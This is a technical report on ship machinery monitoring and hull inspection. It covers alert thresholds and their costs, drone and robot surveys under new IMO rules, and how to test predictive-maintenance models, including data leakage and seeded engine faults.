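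Rossi and colleagues first tried to choose a threshold with the elbow method, a common rule of thumb. The engineer plots the number of false positives against the threshold and picks the point where the curve bends, beyond which raising the threshold removes far fewer false positives. In four runs without any fault, the bend came at 4.5. They judged that this left too many false positives and preferred a threshold between 7.5 and 9.

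The elbow rule set the threshold too low because it uses only the shape of the curve, not the number of alerts an engine room can check. In the fault scenarios, raising the threshold from 3 to 4.5 removed 1,362 false positives and the next step removed only 212, so the curve flattens after 4.5 even though 283 remain. The elbow would be in the same place if every count were ten times higher. Runs without faults also can't show which faults a higher threshold would miss.

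At high thresholds, PREVENT missed some failures on the ship system. In certain combinations of threshold and scenario it predicted none at all, and the researchers warn against setting the threshold too high. The effect is clearer in their second test, on a computer-controlled milling machine, where they treated all ten scenarios as faulty throughout. At a threshold of 7.5, PREVENT predicted a failure at least once in every scenario, but at 9 it predicted none in four scenarios, and at 10.5 none in seven. A threshold of 9 is within the range they recommend for the ship system, so a threshold that suits one machine may be a poor choice for another.

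### Waiting for three readings in a row

The owner can reduce false alerts without raising the threshold by using a persistence rule, which triggers an alert only when several consecutive readings exceed it. In the example of 40 items, one healthy reading in a thousand exceeds the threshold. If the errors were independent, the probability of three in a row would be 0.001³, or one in a billion, and the ship would produce one false alert in nearly 3,000 years.

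But successive errors at sea are often not independent. Suppose that after one exceedance the chance of another an hour later is 50 per cent. The 350 exceedances a year then fall into about 175 runs. A quarter of those last three hours or more, which gives about 44 false alerts a year instead of one in 3,000 years. If the system still catches 90 per cent of faults, precision rises from 1 to about 8 per cent.

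Pestana and Brilhante (2025), in *A digital pheromone-based approach for in-control/out-of-control classification*, averaged eight oil temperatures from each two-minute frying cycle at a potato chip factory. If successive averages were independent, a limit of three standard deviations would give a false alarm every 12.3 hours of production on average, and requiring two exceedances in a row would give one every 229 production days. On 2 January 2025 the data triggered both rules, although production never stopped that day. Successive temperature readings had a correlation of 0.634, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Correlation may not be the only explanation for the alarms, since the oil could have drifted from its target temperature without spoiling the chips.

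An owner can measure the false-alert rate directly instead of assuming that errors are independent. *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* (2018), which deals with attacks on control systems, describes simulating normal operation for a long time at each of several thresholds and counting the false alarms. The user can then read from the resulting table which threshold gives an acceptable false-alarm rate. On a ship, the supplier could replay months of records from healthy equipment through the complete alert rule, including its persistence requirement. The records need to include bad weather, manoeuvring and port stays, because errors are likely to cluster then.

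Persistence also delays the alert. Requiring three consecutive hourly readings adds two hours, which hardly matters for a bearing that wears out over weeks. With monthly readings from a portable instrument, the same rule adds two months, about as long as an eight-week P-F interval. For surges of liquid in oil pipelines, *Identifying Slug Formation in Oil Well Pipelines* (2025) suggests starting with 10 to 20 minutes of persistence when readings arrive every five minutes. In that scheme one normal reading resets the count to zero, so noisy readings can keep restarting it during a real fault. The sequential probability ratio test handles noise better, because one low reading only reduces its running total.

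The pipeline work also suggests blocking new alerts for a while after the first, so that a reading hovering around the limit doesn't set off repeated alerts. On a ship, the block should cover only alerts for the same symptom on the same item, or it could hide a second fault.

Another option is to require a second kind of evidence. *SPECTRA* (2026), a method for monitoring structures, raises an alarm only when, for several consecutive periods, measurements disagree with a physical model of the healthy structure and also show an unusual statistical pattern. An unusual pattern alone isn't enough, because a harmless change in operation can cause one. The second check is useful only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the first. For example, a loose vibration sensor can make both checks wrong if they both use its data.

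### Weighing a missed fault against an inspection

None of these rules determines how many false alerts are acceptable, because that depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that an item has a fault, given its latest readings. An alert on a healthy item costs a needless inspection, *I*. Silence about a faulty one costs *M*, the extra loss compared with finding the fault in time. An alert is worth sending when the expected loss from silence is at least as large as the expected waste, p × M ≥ (1 − p) × I, which rearranges to:

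p ≥ I / (I + M)

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies this formula to computer-security alerts. On a ship, suppose inspecting a ventilation fan costs $200 and missing a fault in it costs $600. The system should send an alert when the probability of a fault reaches 200/800, or 25 per cent. For a critical cooling pump, where an inspection costs $2,000 and a missed fault $400,000, the threshold is 2,000/402,000, or about 0.5 per cent. A 1 per cent chance of a fault therefore justifies an alert for the pump but not for the fan.

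The formula needs trustworthy probabilities: of all the items given a 5 per cent chance of a fault, about one in twenty should turn out to have one. A ship with four faults a year can't check that alone, and many detectors produce only a score. In that case the owner can compare settings on past data. *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* (2026) gives a cost formula for individual periods of data. Applied to whole faults, with *R* for the share of faults caught and *P* for precision, it becomes:

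cost per fault = I × R × (1 − P) / P + M × (1 − R)

The cost of an alert threshold has two parts, the cost of the false alerts that accompany each fault and the cost of the missed faults. The table compares two settings. The sensitive one catches 90 per cent of faults with 1 per cent precision, and the strict one catches 60 per cent with 30 per cent precision.

| | Fan | Cooling pump |
|---|---|---|
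| Sensitive setting | $17,880 | $218,200 |
| Strict setting | $520 | $162,800 |
| No monitoring | $600 | $400,000 |

For the fan, the sensitive setting costs about thirty times as much as having no monitoring, and the strict one saves only $80 per fault before counting the cost of the system. For the pump, both settings are far better than no monitoring. The strict one is cheaper even though it misses four faults in ten, because the sensitive one causes 89 needless inspections for every fault. The sensitive setting would be cheaper if a missed fault cost more than about 290 times as much as an inspection.

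*A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) chooses the alert threshold automatically. It assumes a missed failure costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, calculates the total cost of every possible threshold on the training data and picks the one with the lowest cost. When the data include only a few failures, one unusual case can change which threshold is picked, so an owner should check that neighbouring thresholds cost about the same.

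The cost formula also omits factors that affect real costs. *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* notes that these costs depend on when the first alarm comes and whether repeated alarms about the same fault add to the total. On a ship, they also depend on where it is and what the crew does. Opening a standby pump at anchor costs far less than stopping the main engine in a narrow channel. A false alert also costs more if the crew begins to ignore the system.

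### A warning level and an action level

An owner can set a separate threshold for each response. ABS lists three possible responses when a reading exceeds a limit: repeating the measurement to verify it, changing how often the crew measures, and starting corrective work. If a repeat measurement costs $50 and opening a pump costs $2,000, then 40 false alerts that lead to repeat measurements cost as much as one that leads the crew to open the pump. The owner can therefore set the threshold for repeating a measurement low enough to give early warning and keep the threshold for opening the pump higher.

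Bureau Veritas gives an example with two alert levels for a bearing with a normal surface temperature of 50°C. The warning comes at 4 degrees above or below normal, and the alarm at 15 degrees above. A warning for low temperatures makes sense because an unexpectedly cool bearing may mean that the sensor has come off, which requires checking the sensor, not replacing the bearing.

For vibration, the international standard ISO 20816-3 has separate clauses on setting alarm and trip values, as the contents list published by ISO (2022) shows. A trip shuts the machine down. According to the engineering site Vibrationdata, the standard sets the first level from the machine's own baseline:

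alarm = baseline + 0.25 × upper limit of zone B

Zone B is the range of vibration the standard considers acceptable for long-term running. If its upper limit is 4.5 mm/s, the alarm is set about 1.1 mm/s above each machine's baseline. A pump that normally runs at 2.0 mm/s gets an alarm at 3.1, and one of the same type that runs at 3.5 gets an alarm at 4.6. With a common alarm at 4.5, the smoother pump's vibration could more than double before triggering it. The alarm should normally stay below 1.25 times the zone limit, here 5.6 mm/s, so that a machine already in poor condition when its baseline was recorded doesn't get too high an alarm setting. The trip value depends on how much vibration the machine can withstand, not on its baseline.

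### Limits that follow the load

A generator's exhaust temperature readings may have a standard deviation of 2 degrees around the expected value at a steady 60 per cent load, and 6 degrees at 15 per cent load. Limits of three standard deviations would then be 6 and 18 degrees. If the system used one limit at every load, 18 degrees would be too wide to catch a 10-degree rise at 60 per cent, and 6 degrees would cause frequent false alerts at low load.

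Maione and colleagues put the usual warning and alarm limits at 5 to 10 per cent of the expected value. Such a limit widens as the expected value rises, which helps if the scatter grows too. In the generator example, the exhaust is normally cooler at low load, so a percentage limit would be tightest there, even though the scatter is widest.

Wang, Gan and colleagues (2026) set separate limits for different loads in *Research on dynamic threshold warning and MLOps application for marine diesel engine*. They took about 200,000 records from a diesel generator on the *Xin Hong Zhuan*, a Chinese research and training ship, and divided loads from 0 to 80 per cent into eight equal bands. Each band has its own model of the average exhaust temperature and its own limits for a three-level warning. The models' average error on test data was 1.86 degrees, and the system identified more than 92 per cent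 of simulated faults.

Simulated faults may be easier to detect than real ones. One reason is that the models predict exhaust temperature from load, turbocharger speed and the temperature of the exhaust leaving the turbocharger. A fouled turbocharger, which Wang and colleagues give as an example of a fault, can also change the last two. The predicted temperature could then rise along with the measured one, leaving a smaller residual. The alert limit also changes abruptly between fixed load bands. A generator whose load hovers around 40 per cent keeps crossing between two models, so a persistence rule has to allow for the change of limit. Above 80 per cent load, the ship needs another limit.

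When a ship's operation changes permanently, such as when the owner decides to run it more slowly, Bureau Veritas calls for new baseline readings. The crew should take these only after checking that the machine is healthy.

### Who may change a limit

A chief engineer who gets a false alert every night can stop it by raising the threshold, and may be right to do so. But several small increases by different people can add up to a limit that no longer protects the machine. *Condition Monitoring and Condition Based Maintenance* (2018), from the International Association of Classification Societies, sets common rules for monitoring schemes that influence class surveys. The owner must base alarm and warning limits on the equipment maker's guidelines or a recognised international standard. Machine-learning software may depart from the maker's suggested limits, but the classification society must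 approve the software, considering the maker's recommendations, industry standards and its own experience.

Bureau Veritas' *Condition Monitoring Systems* (2024) allows only the chief engineer or another authorised person to change limits, baselines and sampling times, and requires the system to log each change. If a supplier's shore monitoring centre can also adjust thresholds, the owner should decide in advance who is authorised to do so and how the chief engineer will be told of changes. Otherwise the officer responsible for the scheme may rely on a limit without knowing that someone ashore has changed it.

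The effective threshold can also change without anyone editing it. If a model keeps learning from recent data, its baseline may gradually come to include a worn bearing's vibration, so the residual shrinks while the wear continues. Bureau Veritas says suppliers should avoid continuous learning and repeat the full development process whenever they retrain a model. An owner should treat retraining as a change to the threshold, even if the displayed value stays the same, and run data from past faults through the retrained model to check that it still detects them.

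## Inspecting hulls and tanks with drones, robots and image recognition

A fixed sensor on a pump may take a reading every hour, so a system that misses a fault once usually has another chance to detect it. A ballast tank can go years between inspections, and a missed crack can keep growing until the next one. Anyone judging an automated inspection therefore needs to know how likely a single visit is to find a defect of a given size.

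### A close-up survey by hand

In a close-up survey, a surveyor examines the ship's structure, normally from within arm's reach. The ESP Code, the IMO's programme of enhanced hull inspections, requires these surveys for bulk carriers and oil tankers. The crew first ventilates the tank and removes mud, oil and loose rust. Where the built-in ladders and walkways don't reach, workers put up scaffolding, or the surveyor floats on a raft in a partly flooded tank. The surveyor looks for cracks, corrosion, dents, buckled plates and failing paint.

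A technician also measures the steel with an ultrasonic probe, which sends a pulse of sound into the plate and times the echo from the far side:

thickness = speed of sound × echo time / 2

Sound travels through steel at about 5,900 metres a second, so a 12 mm plate gives an echo after about four millionths of a second. Paint can make the reading too high, because sound moves more slowly through it and the delay is measured as extra steel. Some gauges avoid this by timing the gap between two successive echoes. Both echoes cross the paint twice, so the difference between them is one round trip through the steel. The surveyor compares the result with the minimum thickness for that plate.

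### The same survey with a robot

The inspection firm first chooses a vehicle. Bureau Veritas' *Remote Inspection Techniques* (2025) describes aerial drones, crawlers that cling to the steel with magnets, and remotely operated underwater vehicles for flooded tanks and the outside of the hull. The operator steers the vehicle along a planned route while the surveyor watches live video from its camera.

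A vehicle that measures thickness must also hold its probe steady against the plate. The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) coordinated the drafting of IMO guidelines for these inspections. The October 2025 draft, in IACS's *Amendments to the 2011 ESP Code* (2025), calls for readings accurate to 0.1 mm. A 0.1 mm difference in thickness changes the echo time by about 34 billionths of a second.

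Every image and reading needs a recorded position, but satellite navigation doesn't work inside a steel tank. The operator can instead film frame numbers painted on the structure, or a laser scanner can build a three-dimensional map to compare with the ship's drawings. A ship's frames may be less than a metre apart, so a position error of one metre can send the repair team to a sound weld instead of the cracked one.

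Software then searches the pictures for defects. A typical model is trained on photographs in which people have traced rust, cracks and peeling paint, and it outlines similar areas in new images. Dents and buckling change a plate's shape more than its colour, so laser scans suit them better. In June 2020, a drone filmed the inside of a 19.4-metre-high oil tank on an offshore production vessel while an algorithm searched the live video for cracks, according to DNV's *Autonomous drone inspections move step closer after successful test* (2020).

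Finally, the surveyor reviews the findings, and the method of review strongly affects how many cracks are found. Suppose the surveyor would spot 80 per cent of cracks on the video and the model also marks 80 per cent. If the surveyor watches all the video and also checks the model's marks, a crack is missed only when both miss it. With independent errors, that happens to 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of cracks, so together they find 96 per cent. If the surveyor looks only at images the model has marked, a crack is found only when both detect it, which happens for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent. Real errors are not independent, since a fine crack in a dark corner is hard for both to detect, so the true figures would be closer to 80 per cent in each case. Even so, reviewing only the marked images can find fewer cracks than watching all the video without a model.

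### Dirt, darkness and small openings

Bureau Veritas warns that manholes into double-bottom tanks can be as small as 400 by 400 mm, so a drone must be small to enter. An ultrasonic probe adds size and weight. Bureau Veritas acknowledges in *Remote inspection techniques exposing myths and exploring potential* that drones with such probes can struggle on older ships with severe corrosion, where thickness readings matter most. It suggests adding a pole-mounted probe or sending a crawler. Inside the tank, the stiffeners (ribs welded to the plates) block the camera's view, and some brackets need inspecting from both sides.

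Tanks are dark, and a moving camera needs more light than a fixed one. If a drone drifts at 0.2 metres a second and the shutter stays open for a fiftieth of a second, the image blurs by 4 mm, which can hide a hairline crack. A stronger lamp allows a shorter exposure but may cause glare on glossy paint or an oil film. Mud and rust scale can completely obscure a crack, as marine growth does on the outside of the hull. Ultrasonic probes on drones also need a clean surface, so someone may have to enter the tank to clean it first.

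The draft IMO guidelines test for these conditions with a printed card that the firm fixes to the steel before the survey. While the drone is flying, the surveyor should be able to read lettering down to 1.8 mm, make out 25 numbers of varying contrast and distinguish a series of colours, including the browns and oranges of rust. The draft also sets a minimum camera resolution of 1,280 by 720 pixels, although some members of the drafting group wanted more. If a readable letter needs to be about five pixels high, each pixel can cover no more than 0.36 mm, so at the minimum resolution the picture can't be wider than about 46 cm. Passing the test at that distance doesn't show that a drone can do the survey if it then films the bulkhead from two metres away. Black letters on flat white paper are also easier to see than a crack beside a rusty weld. IACS recommended further trials of the card with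 real equipment.

### Scoring an image model

Developers often score a model's outline by its overlap with one that a person has drawn. They divide the number of pixels inside both outlines by the number inside at least one, which gives the intersection over union. Suppose a photograph of one million pixels shows a rust patch of 100,000 pixels and a crack of 300. The model marks 98,000 pixels, of which 95,000 are on the rust patch and none on the crack.

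rust only: 95,000 / (100,000 + 98,000 − 95,000) = 92.2 per cent

rust and crack: 95,000 / (100,300 + 98,000 − 95,000) = 92.0 per cent

Missing the crack lowers the score by only 0.2 percentage points. The model's pixel accuracy is even higher, at 99.2 per cent. But the model found only one of the two defects, so its recall is 50 per cent per defect and zero for cracks.

A useful result can also have a low overlap score. If a crack is two pixels wide and the model draws it one pixel to the side, the overlap is 33 per cent. If the model draws it two pixels to the side, the overlap is zero, although a surveyor would still find the crack at once. A better test for cracks is to count a defect as found if the mark falls within a stated distance of it.

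Another common measure is the F1 score, which Bureau Veritas includes in its definitions. It combines precision *P*, the share of marks that are right, with recall *R*, the share of defects found:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

The model in the example scores 96 per cent when the score is calculated on pixels, again despite the missed crack. A score calculated on whole defects is more informative, but it gives a missed crack the same weight as a false mark. A missed crack can let water into a hold, while a false mark may mean the surveyor has to check the video again. An owner needs separate figures for how many cracks of each size the model found and how many false marks it made per tank.

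### What ship photographs can teach a model

The public LIACI dataset contains 1,893 images from 17 underwater inspection videos of various ships. *Multi-label Video Classification for Underwater Ship Inspection* (2023) describes a model later trained on these images to list what each one shows. The labels cover parts such as propellers and anodes, along with marine growth, peeling paint, corrosion and "defect". Cracks have no separate label, and the labels apply to the whole image, so they don't show the surveyor where to look.

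The researchers used only 1,561 of the images because the other 332 looked too much like ones they had kept. If near-copies end up in both the training and test sets, the model can score well on test images because they are nearly identical to its training images. Removing near-copies only reduces this problem, because the remaining images average about 92 per video, and those from one video share the same paint, water and camera. Testing how the model does on new ships requires keeping every image of some ships out of training. With 17 videos, developers might train on 13 and test on four, which would give only a rough idea of performance across the world's fleet. The researchers also tried the model on eight clips of inspection video, which are closer to real use than selected stills but too few to cover many kinds of hull and water.

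Photographs taken above water bring other difficulties, such as inconsistent distance, angle and light. *Surface Defect Detection and Evaluation for Marine Vessels using Multi-Stage Deep Learning* (2022) used pictures that inspectors from the paint maker PPG had taken over several years, with no common standard for any of these. Experts labelled about 730 of them for corrosion, fouling and delamination (paint coming away in layers), and 350 for the sections of the hull. The aim was to calculate how much of each section was affected. The inconsistency makes the task harder, but also closer to what a model would face if crews sent in their own photographs.

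ABS tried something similar in an early pilot with Google Cloud and the software firm SoftServe. Surveyors judge by eye what share of a coating has broken down and rate it good, fair or poor. The pilot's software instead counted corroded pixels and converted the percentage into a rating, according to Gu, ABS's director of technology at the time. The project lasted about a month. ABS engineers marked the corrosion in a few hundred photographs for each network they tried, then used 80 per cent for training and 20 per cent for testing. Gu called the results promising but gave no accuracy figure, and the test sets were small. The pilot is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows why coatings attracted developers early. A few wrongly marked pixels barely change the percentage of corrosion, while a crack may occupy only a few pixels in total.

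An owner considering a current product should ask for test results from ships that do not appear in its training images, with separate results for cracks and rust.

### The crack size an inspection can find reliably

No inspection finds every crack, and small ones escape more often than large ones. Engineers describe this with a probability-of-detection curve, which gives the chance of finding a defect of size *a*. They inspect a structure containing defects whose sizes they already know and record for each one whether the inspection found or missed it. They then fit a curve to these results, commonly the logistic one:

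POD(a) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁ ln a))

The fitting procedure picks the values of *b₀* and *b₁* that make the observed pattern of finds and misses most likely. The first shifts the curve towards larger or smaller defects, and the second sets how steeply it rises. With *b₀* = −9, *b₁* = 3 and crack length in millimetres, the curve gives:

| Crack length | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|
| 10 mm | 11% |
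| 20 mm | 50% |
| 40 mm | 89% |
| 80 mm | 98% |

Solving the equation for a 90 per cent chance gives the size that engineers call *a₉₀*:

a₉₀ = e^((ln 9 − b₀) / b₁) ≈ 42 mm

This is only an estimate, because a second trial with different cracks would produce a slightly different curve. Engineers therefore also draw a lower confidence limit for the curve, and call the size at which that limit reaches 90 per cent *a₉₀/₉₅*. In the example it might be 55 mm, and the gap between 42 and 55 mm depends largely on the number of test defects. If engineers repeated the trial many times, about 95 per cent of the trials would give an *a₉₀/₉₅* at least as large as the true *a₉₀*. The 95 per cent describes confidence in the estimate, not the share of cracks found, and at the true *a₉₀* the inspection still misses one crack in ten.

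The logistic curve approaches 100 per cent for very large cracks, which isn't realistic if the camera can't reach part of the tank. If 5 per cent of the welds are out of view and cracks are equally likely everywhere, the true curve levels off at 95 per cent. The logistic curve also doesn't account for false marks, so a model that marked every weld would appear perfect. It applies only to the combination of vehicle, camera, distance, lighting, cleaning, software and surveyor that produced the data, so a curve from a clean test tank is a poor guide to detection in a muddy one.

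Few studies have compared drones with close visual inspection. Bannister, Alliott and Stewart (2025), of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, noted in *Evaluation of the Performance Capability using Drones for Remote Visual Inspection* that such studies were limited, and worked with industrial partners on trials to fill the gap. The Energy Institute's *Remote visual inspection volume three* (2026), which describes a completed series of trials with the same purpose, still called the existing studies limited in number and scope. Results from industrial plant would help shipping, but a surveyor would need to check that the trials included structure as cramped and dirty as a ballast tank.

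### Four million readings on a warship

Gecko Robotics' wall-climbing robots took 4.2 million readings on a single US Navy asset, compared with about 100 by traditional methods, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Gecko Robotics Continues to Expand U.S. Navy Work Around Columbia Class Production* (2024).

So many readings are useful for finding small areas of thin plate. If both methods covered 400 square metres, the robot would take about one reading per square centimetre, including about 300 on a thin patch 20 cm across. A hundred readings scattered at random would have less than a 1 per cent chance of landing on that patch even once. The robot's real advantage is smaller than the 42,000-to-one difference in readings, because human technicians measure where corrosion usually starts rather than at random.

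To work out a detection rate from coverage, someone would have to cut up or closely examine the same steel and count the thin spots that each method found and missed. Poor contact between probe and plate can spoil thousands of readings in a row. An ordinary thickness probe can also miss a crack that runs straight down into the plate, because the crack reflects little sound back to the probe. Gecko Robotics (2026) cites Navy data as showing that its robots find defects that traditional methods cannot. That may well be true, but the claim doesn't include the share of defects that the robots find.

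The second well-known figure is a rudder inspection cut from 11 days to one. Reiner presents this as the length of the inspection, but Robotics 24/7's *Gecko Robotics to Inspect and Maintain U.S. Navy Amphibious Assault Ship* calls it lead time, which can include waiting and preparation. Either way, saving ten days is valuable for a ship in dry dock. The Navy evidently agrees, since it has signed a five-year contract worth up to $71 million that starts with 18 ships (The Next Web, *Gecko Robotics lands $71M Navy deal to send wall-climbing robots inside warships*).

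### What the rules allow

Class rules have allowed remote inspection for some time. IACS told the IMO in *Allowing the use of remote inspection techniques* (2024) that it already permitted robot arms, underwater vehicles and drones in close-up surveys of existing ships. The ESP Code was less clear, so DNV told owners of tankers and bulk carriers in *Survey by remote inspection techniques* to get the flag State's acceptance first.

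On 21 May 2026 the IMO adopted amendments that settle the matter, printed in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026). They take effect on 1 January 2028 unless enough governments object. For bulk carriers, they set these limits:

| Situation | May the surveyor use a drone or robot? |
|---|---|
| Permanent ladders or walkways give access | No |
| There is no permanent access | Yes, subject to the limits below |
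| The ship has passed its third renewal survey, at about 15 years old | Only if the flag State's own government agrees |
| The space requires a hard coating, and it is in less than good condition | No |
| The ballast tank has a soft coating, or has had no hard coating since it was built | No |
| The area has a significant history of corrosion, cracks or buckling | No |

The age limit was disputed. In IACS's *Comments on the report of the Correspondence Group* (2024), the classification societies argued that the attending surveyor should decide on any extra restrictions for older ships. The surveyor can see the ship's condition, while an official ashore mostly has its records. The IMO instead gave the decision to the flag State and barred classification societies from making it on the flag State's behalf.

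A surveyor must be present when an outside firm operates the robot, and must direct the work throughout. The surveyor also picks places at random to check by conventional means. If the robot reveals damage that the surveyor thinks needs attention, a conventional survey must follow. The firm needs its own certificate, which requires a demonstration survey, and its operators need at least a year's experience as assistants on ship inspections. Before each survey, the firm must show that its equipment works in the light, humidity and dust of that tank.

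In a remote survey, the surveyor does not come aboard. IACS's *Remote Classification Surveys* (2022) permits this only where it is as effective as a survey done on board. LISCR's *IMO MSC 111 Meeting summary* (2026), from the company that runs Liberia's ship registry, stresses that using a drone under the new rules does not make a close-up survey a remote one.

The draft guidelines make live video the main means of inspection. Image recognition and other technology may supplement it but cannot justify poorer video. Members of the drafting group disagreed about how far to bring AI into these surveys. LISCR reports that the IMO approved the final guidelines in May 2026 as non-mandatory. In the draft, each inspection system gets a statement of its capabilities after tests on known defects. The sample form has a column for whether the system can detect cracks by itself, filled in with "Yes (AI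 image recognition)". An owner needs more than this to judge the system, and the form would be far more useful if it gave the crack length found 90 per cent of the time and the test conditions.

Given these limits, drones will work mostly in younger ships and well-painted tanks, where cracks are rare. Even a good model will produce many false alarms for each real crack, as a machinery monitor does when faults are rare. The savings also depend on finding nothing serious, because if a serious defect is found, scaffolding is needed after all. The draft therefore calls for the owner to include arrangements for conventional access in the inspection plan before the drone flies.

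## Testing a system before relying on it

A printed card fixed to the steel can show within minutes whether a drone's camera is good enough to inspect a tank. Software that predicts machinery failures can't be tested that quickly, because failures are rare and often take weeks or months to develop. An owner has to gather evidence in stages, starting with old data and test engines, which put no ship at risk.

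| Stage | What the tester does | What passing shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Runs past ship data through the finished system | It would have caught these faults, with this many false alerts | Whether it works on other machines |
| Seeded or simulated faults | Damages a part on purpose, or imitates the damage | It responds to the fault in that form | Whether natural damage looks the same |
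| Bench test | Connects the real sensors, computers and data links, then disturbs them | Readings reach the model and alerts reach a person | Whether the alerts are right |
| Silent running | Runs the system on board but hides its alerts from the crew | How many false alerts this ship would get | How many faults it misses, and how the crew would respond |
| Limited use | Shows alerts to the crews of one or two ships and keeps the old maintenance | Crews can check the alerts and act in time | Whether other ships get the same results |
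| Wider use | Adds ships, then drops old checks one at a time | The results hold across the fleet | Whether they will hold after the next change |

A system that fails an early stage of testing doesn't have to go to sea, but one that passes still needs the next stage. For example, a perfect replay score doesn't show whether a loose cable will stop the system from reporting.

### When the answers leak into the test

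In a replay, the tester compares the system's alerts with the faults in the maintenance records. This is a fair test only if the model was not trained on the same data. Data leakage occurs when information from the test set gets into training, for example when someone cuts one recording into pieces and puts some in the training set and others in the test set. The model can then score well by matching the recording instead of detecting the fault.

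Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, measured the effect on a standard set of bearing recordings from Case Western Reserve University. The damaged bearings have small pits, made with electric sparks, in the inner ring, the outer ring or a ball. The researchers trained a neural network on three recordings, one for each kind of fault, then kept the model fixed and changed only the test recordings. Earlier comparisons had changed the training set too, so a lower score could have come from training on fewer bearings.

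The model's score is the chance that it rates a recording with a given fault above one without that fault, so 50 per cent is no better than guessing. The second column of results comes from Paderborn University's recordings of bearings that wore out in accelerated life tests.

| Test recordings | Case Western | Paderborn |
|---|---|---|
| Bearings the model has never met | 63% | 54% |
| The training bearings under other operating conditions | 100% | 87% |
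| Later parts of the training recordings | 100% | 99% |

The Case Western gap may overstate the effect of leakage because the unfamiliar bearings also had pits of a different size, which could account for some of the drop from 100 to 63 per cent. On a third dataset, from the University of Ottawa, the researchers swapped bearings with severe faults for others with severe faults. Leakage between bearings added only 3 to 6 percentage points, although it affected only part of that test set. Leakage raised the score in all three datasets, but by widely varying amounts.

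A common mistake is to split data in a way that can put the same bearing in both the training and test sets. Vieira and colleagues checked 18 papers from 2025 on bearing faults. Eight had split their data at random and nine by operating condition, and both methods allow this overlap. All 17 reported results of 97 per cent or more. The remaining paper did not explain its split.

Leakage can also lead a buyer to choose the wrong product, because leaked tests favour models that can memorise a lot and hide differences between models by giving them all scores close to 100 per cent. With a clean split of the Case Western data, a random forest using hand-chosen vibration features scored 85 per cent and the neural network at most 75. To catch 90 per cent of the recordings with an outer-ring fault, even the forest would have had to flag 42 per cent of those without one.

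### Splitting by machine, ship and time

The test should resemble the way the owner will use the system. If the crew will replace bearings during the system's life, Vieira and colleagues recommend putting all the data from any one bearing in either the training set or the test set, not both. On a ship it is safer to keep all the data from each pump together, because a new bearing sits in the same casing and under the same sensor as the old one. Where nobody recorded which bearing was installed, the researchers suggest splitting the data by sensor, though a sensor can also pick up vibration from a neighbouring bearing.

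As with hull photographs, a supplier who wants to sell to new customers should keep all data from some ships out of training and test the model on those ships, because pumps on one ship share a crew, a fuel supply and a trading route. Sister ships are nearly identical, so if the model will be used on a different design, the supplier should test it on ships of a different design.

The test data should come from a later period than the training data, because in service the system will work on data recorded after its training data. The tester should leave a gap between the two periods at least as long as the slowest fault takes to develop, so that the same fault doesn't appear in both.

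With five years of records from 12 ships, a supplier might train a model on the first three years of eight ships, choose the alert threshold on the fourth year of two others, and test on the fifth year of the last two. This uses only 28 of the 60 ship-years, but the supplier can use some of the rest by repeating the exercise with different ships held out. A model that learns each ship's own baseline needs to train on the test ship's early healthy months instead, and be tested on its later months.

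Leaks can occur even when the data are split correctly. If the supplier scales the readings using the average of the whole dataset, the test data influence training. If the supplier tries 20 versions of a model on the test ships and reports the best, the test data influence the choice of model. Poor data collection can also reveal which recordings contain faults. If every recording of a fault comes from a ship with a noisy amplifier, the model may learn to detect the amplifier's noise instead of the fault.

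A buyer should ask how many different machines and separate faults the model learned from. In these experiments, training on more bearings gave better results even when the total amount of training stayed the same, so ten million hours of data from only three engines is less useful than it sounds.

### Faults made on purpose

Few owners have enough recorded failures to test a system by replaying them, so testers create some. Dempsey and Brandon, of NASA and the US Army, describe seeded-fault tests, in which engineers run a component with a known fault under conditions like those in service while the monitoring system collects data. Simulation is cheaper, but a simulated fault includes only the effects that the programmer thought of.

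A public set of such tests now exists for ship engines. For *Marine Engine Fault Dataset* (2026), Bahoo Toroody, Bondarenko and colleagues ran a three-cylinder, 257 kW marine diesel on a test bed at Japan's National Maritime Research Institute. They measured its healthy behaviour at loads from 30 to 90 per cent, then imposed five kinds of anomaly, each after about an hour of fault-free running.

| Anomaly | How the researchers imposed it | Engine load | Hours at each load |
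|---|---|---|---|
| Cavitation in the cooling-water pump | Blew compressed air into the pump's suction side | 60 and 85% | 2 |
| Clogged air filter | Covered the filter with tape, a little at a time | 40, 60, 75 and 85% | 2 |
| Fouled air cooler | Changed the set temperature of the air entering the engine | 40, 60, 75 and 85% | 2 |
| Clogged fuel injector, one hole | Welded one nozzle hole shut | 40, 60 and 85% | 1 |
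| Clogged fuel injector, two holes | Welded two nozzle holes shut | Rising in steps from 40 to 75% | 3 in total |
| Worn turbocharger turbine | Partly closed a valve in the exhaust stack | 40, 60 and 85% | 2 |

The engine mostly responded as an engineer would expect. The cylinder with the blocked injector reached a lower peak pressure than the other two, and when two holes were blocked, the difference grew with load. The taped filter had little effect on exhaust temperature at 40 per cent load but a clear effect at 75 and 85 per cent. A system that monitored only exhaust temperature could therefore miss a dirty filter on a ship steaming slowly.

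The welded injector is the closest to a real fault, because its holes are blocked. Tape raises the pressure drop across a filter, as dirt does. But dirt builds up over weeks, and some of it can get through and foul the compressor, while tape leaves no damage once removed.

In real cavitation, the pressure in the pump falls so low that the water boils into small bubbles, which collapse against the impeller and wear away the metal. Injected air also lowers the pressure and makes it pulsate, but air bubbles don't collapse in that way, so they don't make the sharp noise of collapsing vapour or wear the impeller. Bahoo Toroody and colleagues say they reproduced only the symptoms to avoid damaging the pump. The recording that shows the pressure pulsations best came from an extra sensor whose data are not in the main dataset.

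A model trained on the cooler and turbine tests could learn the wrong signs of a fault. The engine's controls adjust the flow of cooling water to hold the air at its set temperature. Raising that setting warms the air by cutting the water flow, whereas a fouled cooler would make the controls increase the flow. Closing a valve after the turbine reduces the turbine's output, but it also raises the pressure of the exhaust leaving the turbine, which worn blades would not do.

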